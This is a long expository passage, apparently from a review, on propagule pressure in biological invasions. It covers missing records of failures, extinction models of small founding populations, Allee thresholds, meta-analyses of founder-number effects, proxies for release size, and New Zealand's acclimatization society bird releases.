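Even an ordinary inventory is more useful if it includes failures. Courtenay and Taylor, two biologists at Florida Atlantic University, listed 39 exotic fish species as established in open waters of the 48 contiguous United States, and another 57 that were known from US waters but had not established. That is an establishment rate of 41%, well below Ruesink's 64%. The comparison is loose, because Ruesink counted first introductions between countries worldwide, and the 57 include only species that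 somebody caught. But the gap is in the direction that survivorship bias would predict.

Many inventories, including newer and larger ones, count only species that became established. *A Global Account of Established Non‐Native Fish Species* (2025) counts 719 such species in the United States, 215 in Mexico and 206 in China. Because it omits the species that failed in each country, it can't be used to calculate an establishment rate. Zenni and Nuñez (2013), in *The elephant in the room*, complained that many authors mention failed invasions only as anecdotes or ignore them altogether. They examined species that were invasive in one place but had failed to invade another, and found that low propagule pressure was one of the recurring explanations.

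Failed introductions are better recorded for birds. The Global Avian Invasions Atlas includes failures among its 27,723 records of 971 species in 230 countries and regions. But *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* could use only 18,544 of those records, covering 688 species, to calculate success rates, a loss of a third of the records. When records are lost because their outcomes are unknown, researchers can still calculate the lowest and highest possible success rates. For example, if 120 of 300 introductions succeeded, 80 failed and 100 have no known outcome, the success rate among known outcomes is 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 73%.

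Without a count of failed introductions, comparisons between species or places can also mislead. *Introduction pathways and establishment rates of invasive aquatic species in Europe* found that the species established in many countries were those that people had introduced to many countries, and that they were no better at establishing than other species. A list of successes alone would make them look like better colonists. Cassey (2003), in *A comparative analysis of the relative success of introduced land birds*, raised the possibility that islands have more introduced birds simply because people took more species there.

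### How missing failures distort the effect of numbers

A second gap in the record makes it hard to test whether larger releases succeed more often. Cassey, Blackburn and colleagues (2004) point out in *Global patterns of introduction effort and establishment success in birds* that nobody recorded propagule pressure for most introductions, so researchers must use a substitute for it or ignore it.

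Where the numbers do exist, failed releases of only a few animals are the most likely to be missing. A pair of escaped finches may die within a week, and few people would write about them, but someone who paid to import 100 pheasants is more likely to record their loss. The table shows the effect on 200 hypothetical releases if the record includes every success but only 10% of the small failures and 80% of the large ones.

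| | Releases of 10 birds | Releases of 100 birds |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 10 | 60 |
| Failed | 90 | 40 |
| True rate | 10% | 60% |
| Failures on record | 9 | 32 |
| Rate on record | 53% | 65% |

In this case, the missing failures shrink the apparent gap in success rates between large and small releases from 50 percentage points to 12, which makes propagule pressure look much less important than it is.

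The distortion arises because the record includes 10% of failed small releases but 80% of failed large ones. If it included only 10% of failures at both sizes, both success rates would be too high (53% and 94%), but the odds of success would still be 13.5 times as high for large releases as for small ones, which is the true ratio. With the uneven record in the table, the ratio falls to 1.7. A record can therefore be useless for estimating the establishment rate but still good for measuring the effect of release size, if its gaps do not depend on that size.

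Repeated releases cause a similar problem. If each failed release has a 10% chance of leaving a record, a species that failed once has a 10% chance of appearing in the data, while one that failed ten times has a 65% chance. The known failures therefore overrepresent species that people released repeatedly, which makes a high propagule number look less helpful to establishment than it is.

Doubtful records of success bias the estimate in the same direction. *Successful population establishment from small introductions appears to be less common* re-examined 23 cases in which birds had supposedly established from fewer than 30 founders, and substantiated only two. Correcting such records strengthens the link between the number of birds released and establishment.

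Other errors would exaggerate the link. *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions* objects that researchers who take totals from historical records often assume people stopped releasing a species once it had established. If people kept releasing it, the total for a successful species includes birds that it didn't need to establish. Pipek et al. (2015) explain that the accuracy of the totals is also disputed for New Zealand, whose records are the basis for several of the best-known analyses. Missing small failures therefore leads researchers to underestimate the effect of propagule pressure, but a given published estimate is not necessarily too low.

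The re-examination of small bird releases recommends, as a gold standard, using only species whose extensive records include some discussion of whether other releases took place. It also notes that historical sources often give minimum numbers, which researchers then treat as actual totals. Where the records fall short, it suggests repeating the analysis with different values to see whether the result changes. The result would change for the small releases in the table. With ten successes and nine failures on record, the estimated success rate is 53% if no failures are missing, 36% if half are missing, and 10% if nine in ten are.

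## Why do small founding populations die out?

A small founding population can die out even in a suitable place because too many of its members happen to die before they breed. A larger population is less likely to die out this way. But extra founders can't save a population that shrinks on average in the conditions where it lands, and many releases fail for that reason. How much a bigger release helps depends on which cause of failure is more common.

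### The arithmetic of bad luck

Take a single founder and let p be the chance that its line of descendants survives. The chance that the line dies out is then 1 − p. If people release N founders and their lines don't affect one another, the chance that every line dies out is (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one survives, and so that the population establishes, is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

*How propagule size and environmental suitability jointly determine establishment success* (Duncan, 2016) starts from the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is the probability that a population of N founders establishes if each founder independently has probability p of leaving a surviving lineage. If p is 5%, 20 founders establish 64% of the time and 100 founders 99% of the time.

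A birth-death process, one of the simplest models of a population, shows where p might come from. Each individual gives birth at an average rate b and dies at an average rate d, at random and regardless of what the others do. Suppose one individual arrives alone and can reproduce without a mate. Its next event is a death with probability d/(b + d) or a birth with probability b/(b + d). After a birth there are two individuals, and the line dies out only if the descendants of both die out. If q is the chance that a line starting from one individual dies out, then:

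q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)]q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b. When births exceed deaths, the second is correct, so N founders all fail with probability (d/b)^N. With b = 1.1 and d = 1, each individual leaves 1.1 offspring on average, and the chances are as follows.

| Founders | Chance of establishing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 10 | 61% |
| 50 | 99% |

Adding eight founders to a population of two raises its chance of lasting by 44 percentage points, but adding eight to a population of fifty raises it by less than one point. The formula also applies at any later time. A population that started with two animals and has grown to fifty has a 99% chance of lasting from then on, so most of the danger is in the first few generations.

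That holds only if the population has room to grow. If food or space keeps it at around a dozen animals, it never reaches a safe size. Any population in a limited space will eventually die out by chance, though a large one may last so long that this makes no practical difference.

If b is equal to or below d, then q = 1 and the population dies out however many founders there are. A larger release delays extinction, but by far less than in proportion to its size. With b = 0.9 and d = 1, a population of ten shrinks to an average of one after 23 average lifespans, and a population of 1,000 does so after 69. An observer returning after 30 lifespans would probably still find descendants of the larger group, about 50 on average, and might wrongly record the population as established.

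The formula underestimates the extinction risk for animals that need a mate. If founders are chosen at random, the chance that they are all the same sex is 50% for two founders, about 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. A pair of escaped finches is therefore much less likely to establish a population than a single pregnant mouse or a plant that can pollinate itself.

Survival also depends on how much the number of offspring varies between individuals. In the birth-death process with b = 1.1 and d = 1, nearly half of all individuals die without reproducing, and a few have many young. If the average stayed at 1.1 but offspring numbers followed a Poisson distribution, a third of individuals would have no young, and a single founder's line would survive about 18% of the time instead of 9%. Species in which a few individuals produce most of the young therefore need more founders for the same chance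 of establishing.

### Growth rate against founder number

The same formula gives the number of founders needed for a 95% chance of establishment.

| Average offspring per individual (b/d) | Founders needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 8 |
| 1.1 | 32 |
| 1.05 | 62 |
| 1.01 | 302 |
| 1 or less | No number is enough |

When births barely exceed deaths, halving the margin between them roughly doubles the number of founders needed for the same chance of establishment. A small release can still succeed if the population grows fast, but a population that fails to replace itself will die out however many founders are released.

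Cassey, Prowse and Blackburn's 2014 simulations of bird introductions support this ranking. The simulations tracked individual birds and varied both the birds' traits and how people released them. The net reproductive rate, the average number of daughters a female produces in her lifetime, had the greatest effect on establishment, followed by the number of birds released. Random changes in the environment and inbreeding mattered less.

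Such rankings depend on the values the modellers try. *Parsing propagule pressure* (Koontz, Oldfather and colleagues, 2018) reports that average growth rates in these simulations ranged from 1.0 to 1.38. The table shows that small differences in growth rate matter most at the lower end of that range. If every simulated species had grown at the same rate, founder number would necessarily have looked more important. The simulations are good evidence that growth rate can matter more than founder number in birds, but they don't give a fixed ratio between the two effects.

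A species' growth rate also varies between good and bad years. If a population multiplies by 1.5 in good years and by 0.6 in bad ones, and the two are equally common, a good year and a bad year together multiply it by 0.9. It therefore loses a tenth of its members every two years, even though the ordinary average of the two rates is 1.05. The relevant average is the geometric mean, here about 0.95. Roth and Schreiber (2014), in *Pushed beyond the brink*, prove for a broad class of models that a population is certain to persist from any starting size only if the geometric mean of its growth at low density is above one. In this example, starting with 1,000 birds instead of ten would not change the trend, because the bad years affect all of them.

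### One large release or several small ones

In the simplest model, only the total number released matters. If each founder has the same chance p of succeeding everywhere, 100 founders all fail with probability (1 − p)^100, whether people release them together or in ten groups of ten. Duncan, Cassey and colleagues (2019) show in *A general model for alien species richness* that when p varies between releases, dividing the same number of individuals among more releases makes establishment more likely.

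Suppose a site is suitable with probability 0.3. Founders at a suitable site have b = 1.1 and d = 1, as before, and founders elsewhere all die. One release of 100 almost always succeeds at a suitable site, so its overall chance of success is about 30%. A release of ten succeeds at a suitable site only 61% of the time, so its overall chance is 18%. But ten releases of ten at independent sites produce at least one success 87% of the time.

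| How 100 founders are released | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One group of 100 | 30% |
| Two groups of 50 | 51% |
| Five groups of 20 | 77% |
| Ten groups of 10 | 87% |
| 100 single founders | 94% |

The single large release wastes most of its founders, because fifty would almost certainly have succeeded at a suitable site and 10,000 would have failed at an unsuitable one. For this reason, Simberloff distinguishes the benefits of larger releases from those of more releases.

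The advantage of dividing the birds depends on the sites being independent. If all ten lie on the same coast and one hard winter would ruin them all, then either every site is suitable or none is, and no way of dividing the birds can raise the chance above 30%. Dividing them is also the wrong plan for someone who needs a population at one particular site, where a group of ten has an 18% chance of establishing and a group of 100 has a 30% chance. The 87% is the chance of establishing at one or more of the sites, which is what matters most with a pest.

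### Why large releases can seem to add little

Differences between sites also change how the chance of success rises with the number of founders released. The table compares three cases in which p, a single founder's chance of success, averages 0.1. In the first, p is 0.1 at every site. In the second, p varies smoothly around that average. In the third, p is 0.2 at half of the sites and zero at the rest.

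| Founders | p the same everywhere | p varies smoothly | Half of the sites hopeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 53% | 45% |
| 50 | 99% | 85% | 50% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 96% | 50% |

The rates start out equal and then separate because variation between sites lowers the success of large releases most. A large group was already almost certain to succeed at good sites, so even better conditions add little to its chances, while bad sites reduce them greatly. Duncan, Blackburn and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying invasion risk*, expect most real data to show success flattening in this way as founder number rises, and conclude that unfavourable environments are often the main reason introductions fail.

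For the smooth case, Duncan and his co-authors describe the variation in p with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one. Two parameters, α and β, set its shape, and the average value of p is α/(α + β). Averaging the chance of failure over all values of p gives:

P = 1 − B(α, β + N)/B(α, β)

Here B is the beta function. The second column of percentages uses α = 1 and β = 9, for which the formula reduces to N/(N + 9). A 99% chance of success then takes 891 founders, compared with 44 if p is 0.1 everywhere.

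Between 1969 and 1984, Australia's national research agency, CSIRO, released dung beetles across the country to clear cattle dung from pastures. One species, *Onthophagus gazella*, established in 223 of 293 releases. The groups ranged from 53 to 7,380 beetles, yet Duncan found that small groups did about as well as large ones. The simple formula with a constant p fitted the results worse than a model that ignored founder number.

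Temperature explained most of the outcomes. All 37 releases failed where the wettest quarter of the year averaged below 15°C, and all 172 succeeded where it averaged above 25°C. The number of beetles released could make much difference only in a narrow band between those temperatures.

The other species, *Onitis alexis*, established in 46 of 98 releases, and larger groups did better. Its sites differed less, and nearly all were poor, with an average p of only 0.0019. If p had been 0.0019 at every site, a release of 60 beetles would have had an 11% chance of establishing, a release of about 365 a 50% chance, and a release of 2,000 a 98% chance. Founder number and rainfall together gave only fair predictions of which releases succeeded.

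This evidence has two limits. CSIRO staff last visited the sites just over four years after release on average, and Duncan counted a population as established if beetles were there on that visit, so some of the successes may have died out later. Also, every group had at least about 50 beetles. *Onthophagus gazella* might well have shown an effect of numbers if released in groups of five. A study that finds no effect of founder number may therefore have compared groups that were all large enough, or sites whose differences hid the effect.

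### How a threshold reverses the advice

Under an Allee effect, unlike in the cases so far, each founder's chances are worse when there are fewer others. One cause is the difficulty of finding a mate. Another is that predators can eat most of a small group but a smaller share of a large one. Roth and Schreiber cite a field study of English oaks in which insects and other invertebrates destroyed up to 90% of the acorns in small crops, but as little as 30% in large ones.

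For mate-finding, Roth and Schreiber use a formula that earlier modellers developed. Let x be the density of females, with an equal density of males. A female finds a mate with probability x/(h + x), where h is the density at which half of the females succeed. If each mated female produces λ daughters, the population multiplies in each generation by:

λx/(h + x)

The population holds steady when this equals one, which happens at x = h/(λ − 1). It grows above that density and shrinks below it. With h = 10, the threshold is 10 females if each mated female has two daughters, 20 if she has 1.5, and 100 if she has 1.1. Slow growth raises the threshold, just as it raised the number of founders needed to survive bad luck.

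If people divide 100 females and as many males equally among ten sites of equal size, with h = 10 and λ = 1.5, each group of ten females is below the threshold of 20. Only half of the females in a group find mates, and they produce 7.5 daughters on average. A smaller share of those daughters find mates, and the averages in the next three generations are 4.8, 2.4 and 0.7. Each group shrinks by a larger fraction every generation, even at suitable sites. If people instead release all 100 females and the males at one suitable site, the next generation has about 136 females.

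If sites are again suitable with probability 0.3, one large release still has about a 30% chance of establishing a population, while the chance for ten small ones drops from 87% to nearly zero. Two groups of 50 females would both start well above the threshold, and the chance that at least one succeeds is still about 51%. Four groups of 25 could in theory reach 76%, but they would start so close to the threshold that a few early deaths could push them below it. The best plan is to make as many releases as possible while keeping each group comfortably above the threshold, but people often don't know where the threshold is. Organisms that reproduce without a mate may not have this particular threshold, and whether AI agents have any such threshold is a separate question.

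The threshold is also less absolute when growth varies from year to year. Roth and Schreiber simulated the mate-finding model 10,000 times for each starting density, letting λ fluctuate around a typical value of 1.1. Larger fluctuations made populations that started at low density more likely to persist, and those that started at high density less likely. A population below the threshold dies out if it follows the average course, so only an unusually good run of years can save it, while an unusually bad run can wipe out a population above the threshold that would otherwise have grown.

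Large fluctuations are even more dangerous in models that include crowding. Crowding limits how large a population can grow, so large fluctuations can still push it below the threshold. Roth and Schreiber show that in these models, a population that tends to decline at low density can persist only if the fluctuations are small enough.

A strong Allee effect makes the curve of success against founder number S-shaped, with very low success below the threshold and a steep rise around it. Differences between sites have the opposite effect, lowering success among the largest groups. The two effects can mask each other, and Duncan notes that his models can detect an Allee effect only if the environment doesn't vary much. Failing to find a threshold in field data is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one.

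### Repeated releases in the same place

When people release animals in the same place year after year, the groups are not independent. Newcomers may breed with survivors of earlier releases or compete with them for food. They can also start a new population where an earlier group has died out.

Models give conflicting results on whether several small releases work better than a single large one. Koontz and colleagues review several models in which the total number released is fixed. In some, several small releases do better, at least when Allee effects are absent, while in others one large release does better. In the simulations by Cassey, Prowse and Blackburn, one large release always did best, even in highly variable environments. Several small releases had done better in an earlier model, and they suggested that the results differed because their simulated populations had low growth rates,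 whereas the population in the earlier model doubled each generation.

Koontz and colleagues then tested this with red flour beetles. They put a total of 20 beetles into each of 842 small boxes of corn flour, a food on which the species' populations grow slowly. Some boxes received all 20 at once, and others received them over two, four or five generations. After seven generations, about 80% of the populations founded by one or two releases were still alive, compared with about 98% under the most successful schedule with more releases. The expected growth rate was low, around 1.1 to 1.2 per generation, so slow growth alone does not make a single large release the better choice.

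Part of this advantage comes from timing, because populations that received beetles over several generations had less time to die out after the last arrival. When Koontz and colleagues instead compared all schedules three generations after the final release, the best schedule had 99% survival, but the single release of 20 was no longer clearly worse. Seven generations is also a short time to test whether a population can sustain itself.

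The new beetles also restarted populations that had died out. This happened at least once in 104 of the 602 populations that received more than one release. It can therefore be worth keeping further arrivals out even after a first group has failed.

The beetle results may overstate how well small releases do, because Koontz and colleagues assumed that the females had already mated when they arrived, so a single female could found a population. In an experiment by Sinclair and Arnott with *Hemimysis anomala*, a small shrimp-like crustacean, one large release led to larger populations and better survival than several small ones with the same total. *Ecological and genetic effects of introduced species on their native competitors* (2012) cites an experiment with *Daphnia*, or water fleas, in which the total number released predicted persistence well, and considering the size and frequency of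 releases separately improved the prediction little. But the researchers in that experiment stopped adding water fleas once a population had died out, which, as Koontz and colleagues point out, removed one of the main benefits of repeated releases.

*Genetic diversity in introduced populations with Allee effect* (2013) simulated repeated releases with an Allee threshold of 50. When each release was below the threshold, the populations that succeeded had received more releases than those that succeeded without an Allee effect. There was no noticeable difference when a single release exceeded the threshold.

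Continued arrivals can also sustain a small population for years before it starts to grow quickly. Drake and Lodge (2006), in *Allee Effects, Propagule Pressure and the Probability of Establishment*, found that populations with an Allee effect can tend to be either small or large, with few in between. They suggest this may be why a species can go unnoticed or seem harmless for a long time and then spread quickly. A population that has stayed small for twenty years may therefore need only one good season to start growing without further arrivals.

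Small populations also become inbred. As a rule of thumb, N unrelated founders carry 1 − 1/(2N) of the genetic variation in their source population, which is 75% for two founders and 95% for ten. But if the population stays at ten breeding animals for ten generations, it keeps only about 60% of the variation. Inbreeding tends to reduce survival and fertility, which matters most when growth is already slow. If it lowers the average number of offspring from 1.1 to 1.05, the number of founders needed for a 95% chance of establishing nearly doubles, from 32 to 62.

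Later arrivals can replace some of the lost variation, especially if they come from several sources, and Simberloff argues that a steady supply may remove the genetic disadvantage of a small start. But the supply has to be large or frequent enough. In the bird simulations, several small releases did worse than one large one, and inbreeding widened the gap. In the flour beetles, repeated releases may have limited inbreeding, although Koontz and colleagues think adaptation to the new food also helped.

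## How well does the number released predict success?

Larger releases succeed more often in nearly every group of organisms studied, and few other predictors are as consistent. But the relationship is only moderate on average, so the number released is a poor predictor of whether any particular release will succeed.

### A count of 64 cases

Colautti, Grigorovich and MacIsaac (2006), in *Propagule pressure*, scanned about 1,000 abstracts for traits that distinguish successful invaders from other species, or invaded habitats from other habitats. Of the 242 studies they kept, only 70 (29%) considered propagule pressure. It was positively associated with success in 55 of the 64 cases where researchers considered it, and negatively associated in none.

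Most other factors were less consistent than propagule pressure. Habitat disturbance helped invaders in 46 of 63 cases and hindered them in eight. Large body size went with success in eight cases and with failure in six. A few factors were as consistent as propagule pressure. In 22 of 26 cases, successful invaders used much the same habitats as the comparison species, which were usually native. A history of invading elsewhere, or a wide range, went with success in all six cases. General human activity went with success in 22 of 26 cases, but it is partly a measure of propagule pressure, since busy places receive more seeds and stowaways.

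The count has weaknesses. Colautti and colleagues used only results that appeared in abstracts, where authors tend to leave out factors that made no difference. They also pooled establishment and spread with later abundance and impact. Their tables show 45 positive results out of 50 for establishment and spread, and 10 out of 14 for abundance and impact. Some studies used the same releases, such as those of birds in New Zealand. The count also measures how consistently studies found an effect, not how large the effect was. A study with thousands of releases might detect a rise in success from 50% to 53% and count as much as one that found a rise from 5% to 95%.

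Colautti and colleagues proposed using propagule pressure as a null model, the explanation researchers should rule out before they credit any other. They reasoned that people don't choose species at random. Flowering rush, a water plant, grows around the North American Great Lakes in two forms, and the one with larger flowers is more widespread. That form produces very few viable seeds, so it is more likely to have spread because people planted it more often than because its flowers attract pollinators. Under the null model, the two forms should establish equally often when people introduce equal numbers of each, and an experiment can test that.

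Success could also lead to more releases, because people may keep releasing species that do well. Colautti and colleagues reply that accidental introductions show the same pattern, although nobody chooses those species for their success. For example, nature reserves with more visitors have more non-native plants. But visitors also trample the ground, so this example doesn't isolate the effect of the seeds they carry. Colautti and colleagues also reply that experiments on single species show a positive effect. This is more convincing, because the experimenter decides how many individuals each site receives.

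### The average effect

Cassey and colleagues measured how strongly propagule pressure affects establishment. They began with about 3,000 papers and kept 56, published between 1986 and 2016, that tested this effect statistically. These papers contained 96 results, which the team converted to Zr, a correlation coefficient transformed so that it can be averaged across studies. The mean Zr was 0.47, with a 95% credible interval of 0.34 to 0.59.

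A Zr of 0.47 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.44, where zero means no relationship and one means a perfect one. Propagule pressure therefore accounts for about 19% of the variation in outcomes (the square of the correlation).

A correlation of 0.44 can still make a large practical difference. Suppose half of all releases are large and half are small, and 72% of the large ones succeed but only 28% of the small ones. The correlation between size and success is then 0.44, and a large release is more than two and a half times as likely to succeed as a small one. Even if only size and luck affected these releases, size would account for just 19% of the variation in success, and luck for the rest. In real data, the unexplained 81% is a mixture of chance, poor measurement and other causes such as climate, and we can't work out from the correlation how much each contributes.

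Cassey and colleagues call the effect remarkably consistent, which is a fair description of the averages, since the mean was positive in every subset of the data they examined. But individual results varied widely, and sampling error accounted for only about 3% of that variation. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread the team estimated, about 15% would be negative. The published results include at least one negative relationship, which the team attributes to a study of fish in California.

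The team found only partial explanations for this variation. Effects were weaker in the 34 results from multivariate analyses, which include other possible causes alongside propagule pressure. Some of those causes are correlated with propagule pressure. For example, if people release fertile species in larger numbers, some of fertility's effect will look like an effect of the number released unless the analysis includes fertility. Yet accounting for the type of analysis barely reduced the spread of the results.

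Effects were also smaller for plants than for animals, perhaps because many plants can reproduce without a mate and so suffer less from small numbers. Only ten of the 96 results concerned plants, though, so the size of the difference is uncertain. In studies that recorded the number of individuals released, the effect was weaker where releases ranged into the thousands, as the theory of small populations predicts.

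Researchers who find no effect may be less likely to publish, which would inflate the average. Cassey and colleagues checked whether less precise studies reported unusually large effects, which would be a sign of this bias, and found no such tendency (P = 0.61). This is reassuring, but the test would miss a bias that affected precise and imprecise studies equally, and it can't correct for failed releases that nobody recorded.

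### What ten times as many founders achieve

Experiments avoid both missing records and the problem of people favouring successful species. Cassey and colleagues found 11 experiments with usable raw data, covering 14 relationships between founder number and survival, nine in invertebrates and five in vertebrates. In each experiment, researchers started populations with different numbers of founders and counted how many populations still existed after a set time of more than one generation.

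Each tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of establishment by 11.1, with a credible interval of 7.0 to 18.5. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so success doesn't become 11 times as likely. If ten founders have a 10% chance, their odds are 1 to 9, or 0.11. Multiplying by 11.1 gives 100 founders odds of 1.23, or a chance of about 55%. The ends of the interval give chances of 44% and 67%.

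The same multiplier has different effects on the chance of success depending on where a species starts.

| Chance with 10 founders | With 100 founders | With 1,000 founders |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 55% |
| 10% | 55% | 93% |
| 50% | 92% | 99% |

Doubling the number of founders roughly doubles the odds of success, so when the chance of success is low, it roughly doubles too. If 10 founders have a 10% chance, 20 have a 19% chance. The curve N/(N + 9), which describes founders whose prospects vary smoothly between sites, behaves nearly the same way. Its odds are N/9, so ten times as many founders have ten times the odds.

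In the experiments, success rose most steeply between 10 and 100 founders. Cassey and colleagues conclude that managers should try to keep releases in single figures, but that only complete exclusion removes the risk. The steepest rise could occur at different numbers for other animals or conditions. For example, for a species in the table's top row, success rises by 9 percentage points between 10 and 100 founders and by 45 between 100 and 1,000.

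Keeping each release small is also not enough to prevent establishment if there are many releases. Extending the table's middle row to a single founder gives about a 1% chance of establishment. At that rate, 100 independent escapes by single animals that can breed alone would start at least one population 63% of the time.

These experiments give the best evidence that releasing more animals makes success more likely, but they are weaker evidence of how much numbers matter outdoors. Experimenters usually put their animals somewhere they can live, and they choose the founder numbers, often ones they expect to make a difference. The minimum time was also only just over one generation, so some of the surviving populations may already have been shrinking.

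### Is it the strongest predictor?

Cassey and colleagues describe propagule pressure as "the most consistent and strongest determinant" of establishment. Their analysis supports "most consistent" better than "strongest", because they calculated an average effect only for propagule pressure and so couldn't compare it with climate, species traits or any other predictor. Ranking the predictors requires data on several of them for the same introductions.

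*Determinants of vertebrate invasion success in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2006) is one of the broadest comparisons, testing 20 factors on all 2,362 species of freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent. Propagule pressure and human affiliation (being a pet, a domestic animal or a species that lives around people) were the two strongest predictors of success across introduction, establishment and spread. Human affiliation still mattered after accounting for propagule pressure. Animals used to living around people may find familiar food and shelter in any town, or, if the records of introductions were incomplete, affiliation may partly reflect unrecorded releases.

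People can also help a species at one step of an invasion without helping it at the next. Game animals were much more likely than other species to be brought to the other continent, because hunters wanted them, but once there they tended to establish and spread less often. A study based only on which game species were brought over would therefore overestimate how well they establish.

Gravuer, Sullivan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about people's role in the success of true clovers in New Zealand in *Strong human association with plant invasion success*. They started from the problem that biology alone does not easily explain why some plants succeed and others fail.

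Climate is the main rival to propagule pressure as a predictor of establishment, but it was not among the 20 factors that Jeschke and Strayer tested. In *Predicting establishment success for alien reptiles and amphibians*, Bomford, Kraus and colleagues (2008) compared 69 species that had established in Britain, California or Florida with 116 that had failed there. For every weather station in each place, they scored how closely 16 measures of temperature and rainfall matched conditions somewhere in the species' range elsewhere. Successful species had closer matches and had established more often in other parts of the world. The size of a species' range made no significant difference.

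A model built on these factors and on the animals' taxonomic group correctly classified 78% to 80% of cases that had not been used to fit it. Predicting failure every time would have been right for 63%, so the model improved on that by about 16 percentage points. It did not include the number of animals released. Success elsewhere may partly reflect that number, though, because a popular pet is likely to escape often in several countries.

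Bomford and colleagues also summarize a review by Hayes and Barry of 24 studies on six groups of animals. Only three characteristics predicted establishment consistently across the groups: propagule pressure, success elsewhere, and a good match of climate or habitat. The last two therefore also have broad support, even if propagule pressure has been tested more often. Species traits were less consistent predictors. *Introduction pathway and climate trump ecology and life history* also found that traits had weak effects in frogs and toads, while climate and the way the animals arrived mattered most. The way they arrived may partly reflect how many came, but the records rarely include accurate numbers.

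Studies of plants disagree on how well the number released predicts success. *Ecological similarities and dissimilarities between donor and recipient regions* (2025) found that the strongest predictors of where plants had established around the world were a similar climate and the difference in native plant diversity between the old region and the new one. Plants established more often where there were fewer native species. By contrast, *Synergistic Effects of Microenvironmental Heterogeneity and Propagule Pressure* (2025) found that the amount of seed was the strongest predictor in a seed experiment on a wetland plant in an arid region. Dense sowing partly made up for the lack of moisture higher on the slopes.

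These results are compatible because, as in the bird simulations, the ranking depends on how much each predictor varies in the data. If someone releases between ten and 10,000 frogs into each of ten similar ponds, the number released will explain most of the variation in outcomes and climate almost none. If they instead release 100 frogs into each of ten ponds from Iceland to Florida, climate will explain a great deal of the variation and the number released none. We should therefore expect climate to predict success better in global surveys, which cover many climates, than in an experiment on one slope, which covers a narrow range.

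*Herping the African Continent*, a 2026 review of introduced reptiles and amphibians, attributes most failures of escaped terrarium animals to low propagule pressure. But it adds that no number of arrivals will produce a lasting population if the climate or habitat is unsuitable. Green iguanas, for example, could establish in western and central Africa but not in the south.

Even a good climate and plenty of seed may not be enough for a species to invade. *Pine invasions* studied 12 widely planted pine species that have invaded many regions, and included places where the trees had shed seed for decades without invading. Similar climates predicted where the pines succeeded, but not where they failed. These failures involve spread from plantations as well as establishment, but they show that decades of seed don't guarantee success, even for species known to invade.

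### When nobody counted the founders

Where nobody recorded the number released, researchers often use a proxy, something measurable that should rise and fall with it. Examples include how many nineteenth-century nursery catalogues offered a plant, or how common a bird was in Taiwan's pet markets. The 26 results based on proxies showed effects just as strong as the 70 based on direct measures, although Cassey and colleagues had expected proxies to give weaker results because they are less exact.

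Proxies for the number released may simply work well, but they may also capture other advantages. Nurseries keep selling plants that grow well in local gardens, so the number of catalogues listing a plant reflects both how many were planted and how well the climate suits it. Such a proxy could predict establishment as well as a true count, or better, while exaggerating the effect of the number released.

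According to *What Is the Impact of Accidentally Transporting Terrestrial Alien Species?*, each extra kilogram of goods brings fewer new species when two countries already trade heavily, because the most common stowaways have already arrived. Suppose the first 1,000 crates from a country carry 20 species of insect, and the next 1,000 carry just as many insects but only five new species. Trade and the number of insects have both doubled, but the number of species has risen by only a quarter. Trade volume would then be a reasonable proxy for the total number of insects arriving but a poor one for colonization pressure, the number of species arriving. A simulation by Lockwood and colleagues also showed that propagule pressure and colonization pressure don't rise in proportion, and they called for more research on how well such proxies work.

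The size of a national economy is an even less specific measure of propagule pressure. *Analysing factors underlying the reporting of established non-native species* (2025) found that simple models using national figures for research, the economy or land use accurately predicted how many established non-native species European countries report. Rich countries import more goods, but they can also pay more biologists to look for the species that arrive with those goods. If an analysis uses wealth as a proxy for propagule pressure, better recording could look like more invasions.

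*Global Patterns of Niche Changes in Alien Mammals* (2026) estimates introduction effort as √(L × P), where L is the number of places where people introduced a species and P is the number of pathways by which it came. A mammal introduced in nine places by four pathways scores 6. One introduced in a single place by one pathway scores 1, whether people released two animals or 2,000. The score is closer to propagule number than to propagule size, so it can't show whether larger groups succeed more often.

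Some newer studies also assume the effect instead of testing it. *Risk of introduction and establishment of alien vertebrate species* covers fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals near national borders. It assumes, based on earlier work, that propagule pressure is one of the main causes of establishment, and then estimates that pressure with proxies. Its maps may be useful to border agencies, but a high risk score on them is not new evidence that releasing more animals makes establishment more likely.

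A proxy for the number released can correlate with success through arithmetic alone. Bomford and colleagues used the number of jurisdictions (countries, states or provinces) where people had introduced a reptile or amphibian species. All 34 species introduced to more than ten jurisdictions had established in at least one. But about half of all the introductions in their data succeeded. If every species had a 50% chance in each jurisdiction, regardless of how many animals people released there, a species introduced to 11 jurisdictions would still establish in at least one more than 99.9% of the time.

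## What did the bird releases of the acclimatization societies show?

In New Zealand, the bird species that settlers released in larger numbers were more likely to establish wild populations. Critics have argued since 2011 that this result is misleading, because people kept releasing species that were already thriving. Their main statistical case rests on an error, but some of their complaints about the records are justified. Worldwide data suggest that the kind of bird and where it was released together explain more of the outcomes than the number of birds released.

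### Clubs for importing birds

Acclimatization societies were clubs that imported animals and plants and tried to settle them in the wild. Colonists founded them throughout New Zealand in the later nineteenth century, and members' annual dues helped buy the birds. Some members wanted game to shoot, others missed the birds of home, and farmers wanted help with insects. An account from 1907 describes a train that stopped because the caterpillars it had crushed made the rails too slippery, and a farmer who used 1,600 sheep to trample a mass of advancing caterpillars. Colonists therefore looked for insect-eating birds that bred fast and did not migrate in winter.

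Ecologists later became interested in these releases because they amounted to an experiment that nobody could run today. The societies took many species to the same islands within a few decades, often noted how many birds they released, and recorded failures as well as successes. For example, starlings established but European robins did not.

However, the societies did not choose at random how many birds of each species to release. If they ordered more of the birds that bred fast and stayed all year, those species may have succeeded partly because of their habits. Most later studies also depend on a single 1922 book by G. M. Thomson, who complained that some societies kept careless records. A 1981 handbook of introduced birds adds little independent evidence on New Zealand's passerines, the order of perching birds that includes sparrows, finches and starlings, because it cites Thomson's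 book for 172 of their 181 introductions.

### Three studies of the same birds

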